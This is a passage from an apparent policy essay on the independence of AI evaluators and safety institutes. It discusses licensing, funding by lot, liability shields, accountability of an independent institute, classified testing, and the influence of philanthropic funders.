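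The federal bill would make evaluation compulsory and require evaluators to be licensed. It also asks CAISI to develop evaluation standards. The Department of Commerce, whose secretary used CAISI's DeepSeek results to declare that American AI dominates, would issue the licences. An evaluator that wanted to keep its licence would have a reason to stay on good terms with the department, and a Chinese reader would notice this. A licence from California would look a little less political, although the state has a large stake in the success of the AI companies based there.

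In the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues, none of the three measures includes a central fund or random assignment of evaluators. A developer could therefore choose the most lenient evaluator that met the requirements, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. Licensing limits how lenient that evaluator can be, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and the threat of losing their certificates didn't stop most of the false reports.

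Two other measures could change evaluators' incentives. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot programme that lets companies that pass an evaluation use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. This makes a pass more valuable to companies and gives them a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This would prevent developers from using lawsuits to suppress harsh reports, but it would also prevent people harmed by a model from suing an evaluator that had carelessly passed it.

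Lawmakers could improve on all of these by combining parts of them. The Illinois obligation would give evaluators work, and a licensing body outside the Commerce Department could check their competence. A levy on developers could finance a fund that paid evaluators and assigned them by lot. This would resemble the Gujarat scheme, and if the licensing body reran some of the tests, it would include that scheme's repeat checks too. The combination would mostly protect evaluators from developers, because a foreign government would still see American evaluators working under American law.

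### Can an independent institute be held to account?

Rules that stop ministers from cutting an institute's budget, dismissing its staff or blocking its publications may also stop anyone from correcting its mistakes. Suppose its director becomes convinced that one unlikely danger matters more than any other and spends five years and most of the budget on it. The same rules would prevent a minister from intervening, even with good reason.

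This drawback is the reason for giving an institute operational independence but not goal independence. If the institute is studying the wrong dangers, the legislature can change its mandate. It would have to do so publicly and only for future work, so it could not use the change to suppress an existing finding. A minister who privately asks the director to drop a paragraph also makes the institute accountable, but to the minister's own interests.

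The public can also hold an institute to account by checking its work, so publication by default supports accountability as well as independence. Ministers don't need the power to edit a report if competing experts can read the methods, rerun the tests and point out mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disputes to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original test.

The argument for independence is weaker for classified work. If the public can't see the results and ministers can't interfere, a few people inside the institute would make important judgements with almost no outside check. Legislators with security clearance could review the work, as they do for intelligence agencies in some countries, but few of them could tell a good AI evaluation from a bad one. For this kind of testing it is probably reasonable to accept more government supervision, and to tell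 foreign readers not to give the results much weight.

Somebody also has to be able to remove an incompetent or dishonest director. Requiring a stated reason and a hearing would make this slower, but the public would find out why the director left. After the quick changes in CAISI's leadership in 2026, outsiders could only guess whether a director's departure was related to the centre's findings.

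### Philanthropic money

Charitable grants can free an evaluator from dependence on developers and ministers, but philanthropists also have views about AI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risks, has published its opinion that tests of AI capabilities are not on track for the role people expect them to play. A funder that holds this view will naturally support work on such tests. An evaluator that depends on its grants may then have few staff left to study biased hiring software or chatbots that encourage self-harm.

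This influence mostly affects which questions an evaluator asks. A foundation worried about bioweapons has no obvious reason to prefer one company's model over another's, so it threatens impartiality less than a developer does. It may still prefer alarming results because they make its cause look more urgent. No public evidence shows that a philanthropic funder has changed an evaluator's result, but readers should allow for the possibility, as they would with a ministry.

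Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and AI companies' staff often share social circles and "similar schools of thought" about the risks, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". Separate funding wouldn't prevent this. Three evaluators with different funders could all overlook the same danger because their staff had the same training and read the same papers. In the earlier worked example, two passes from separate evaluators were more convincing than two from one only because the evaluators' chances of capture were independent.

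Koivula and Tlaie object on more practical grounds that philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small for the amount of testing governments now want. A foundation can change its priorities as suddenly as a new minister can, without having to explain itself to voters. An evaluator could limit the risk by capping each funder's share of its income and asking for multi-year grants. It could also look for funders who disagree with one another, such as a foundation worried about catastrophe and a consumer group worried about everyday harm, because a result that disappointed one might well please the other.
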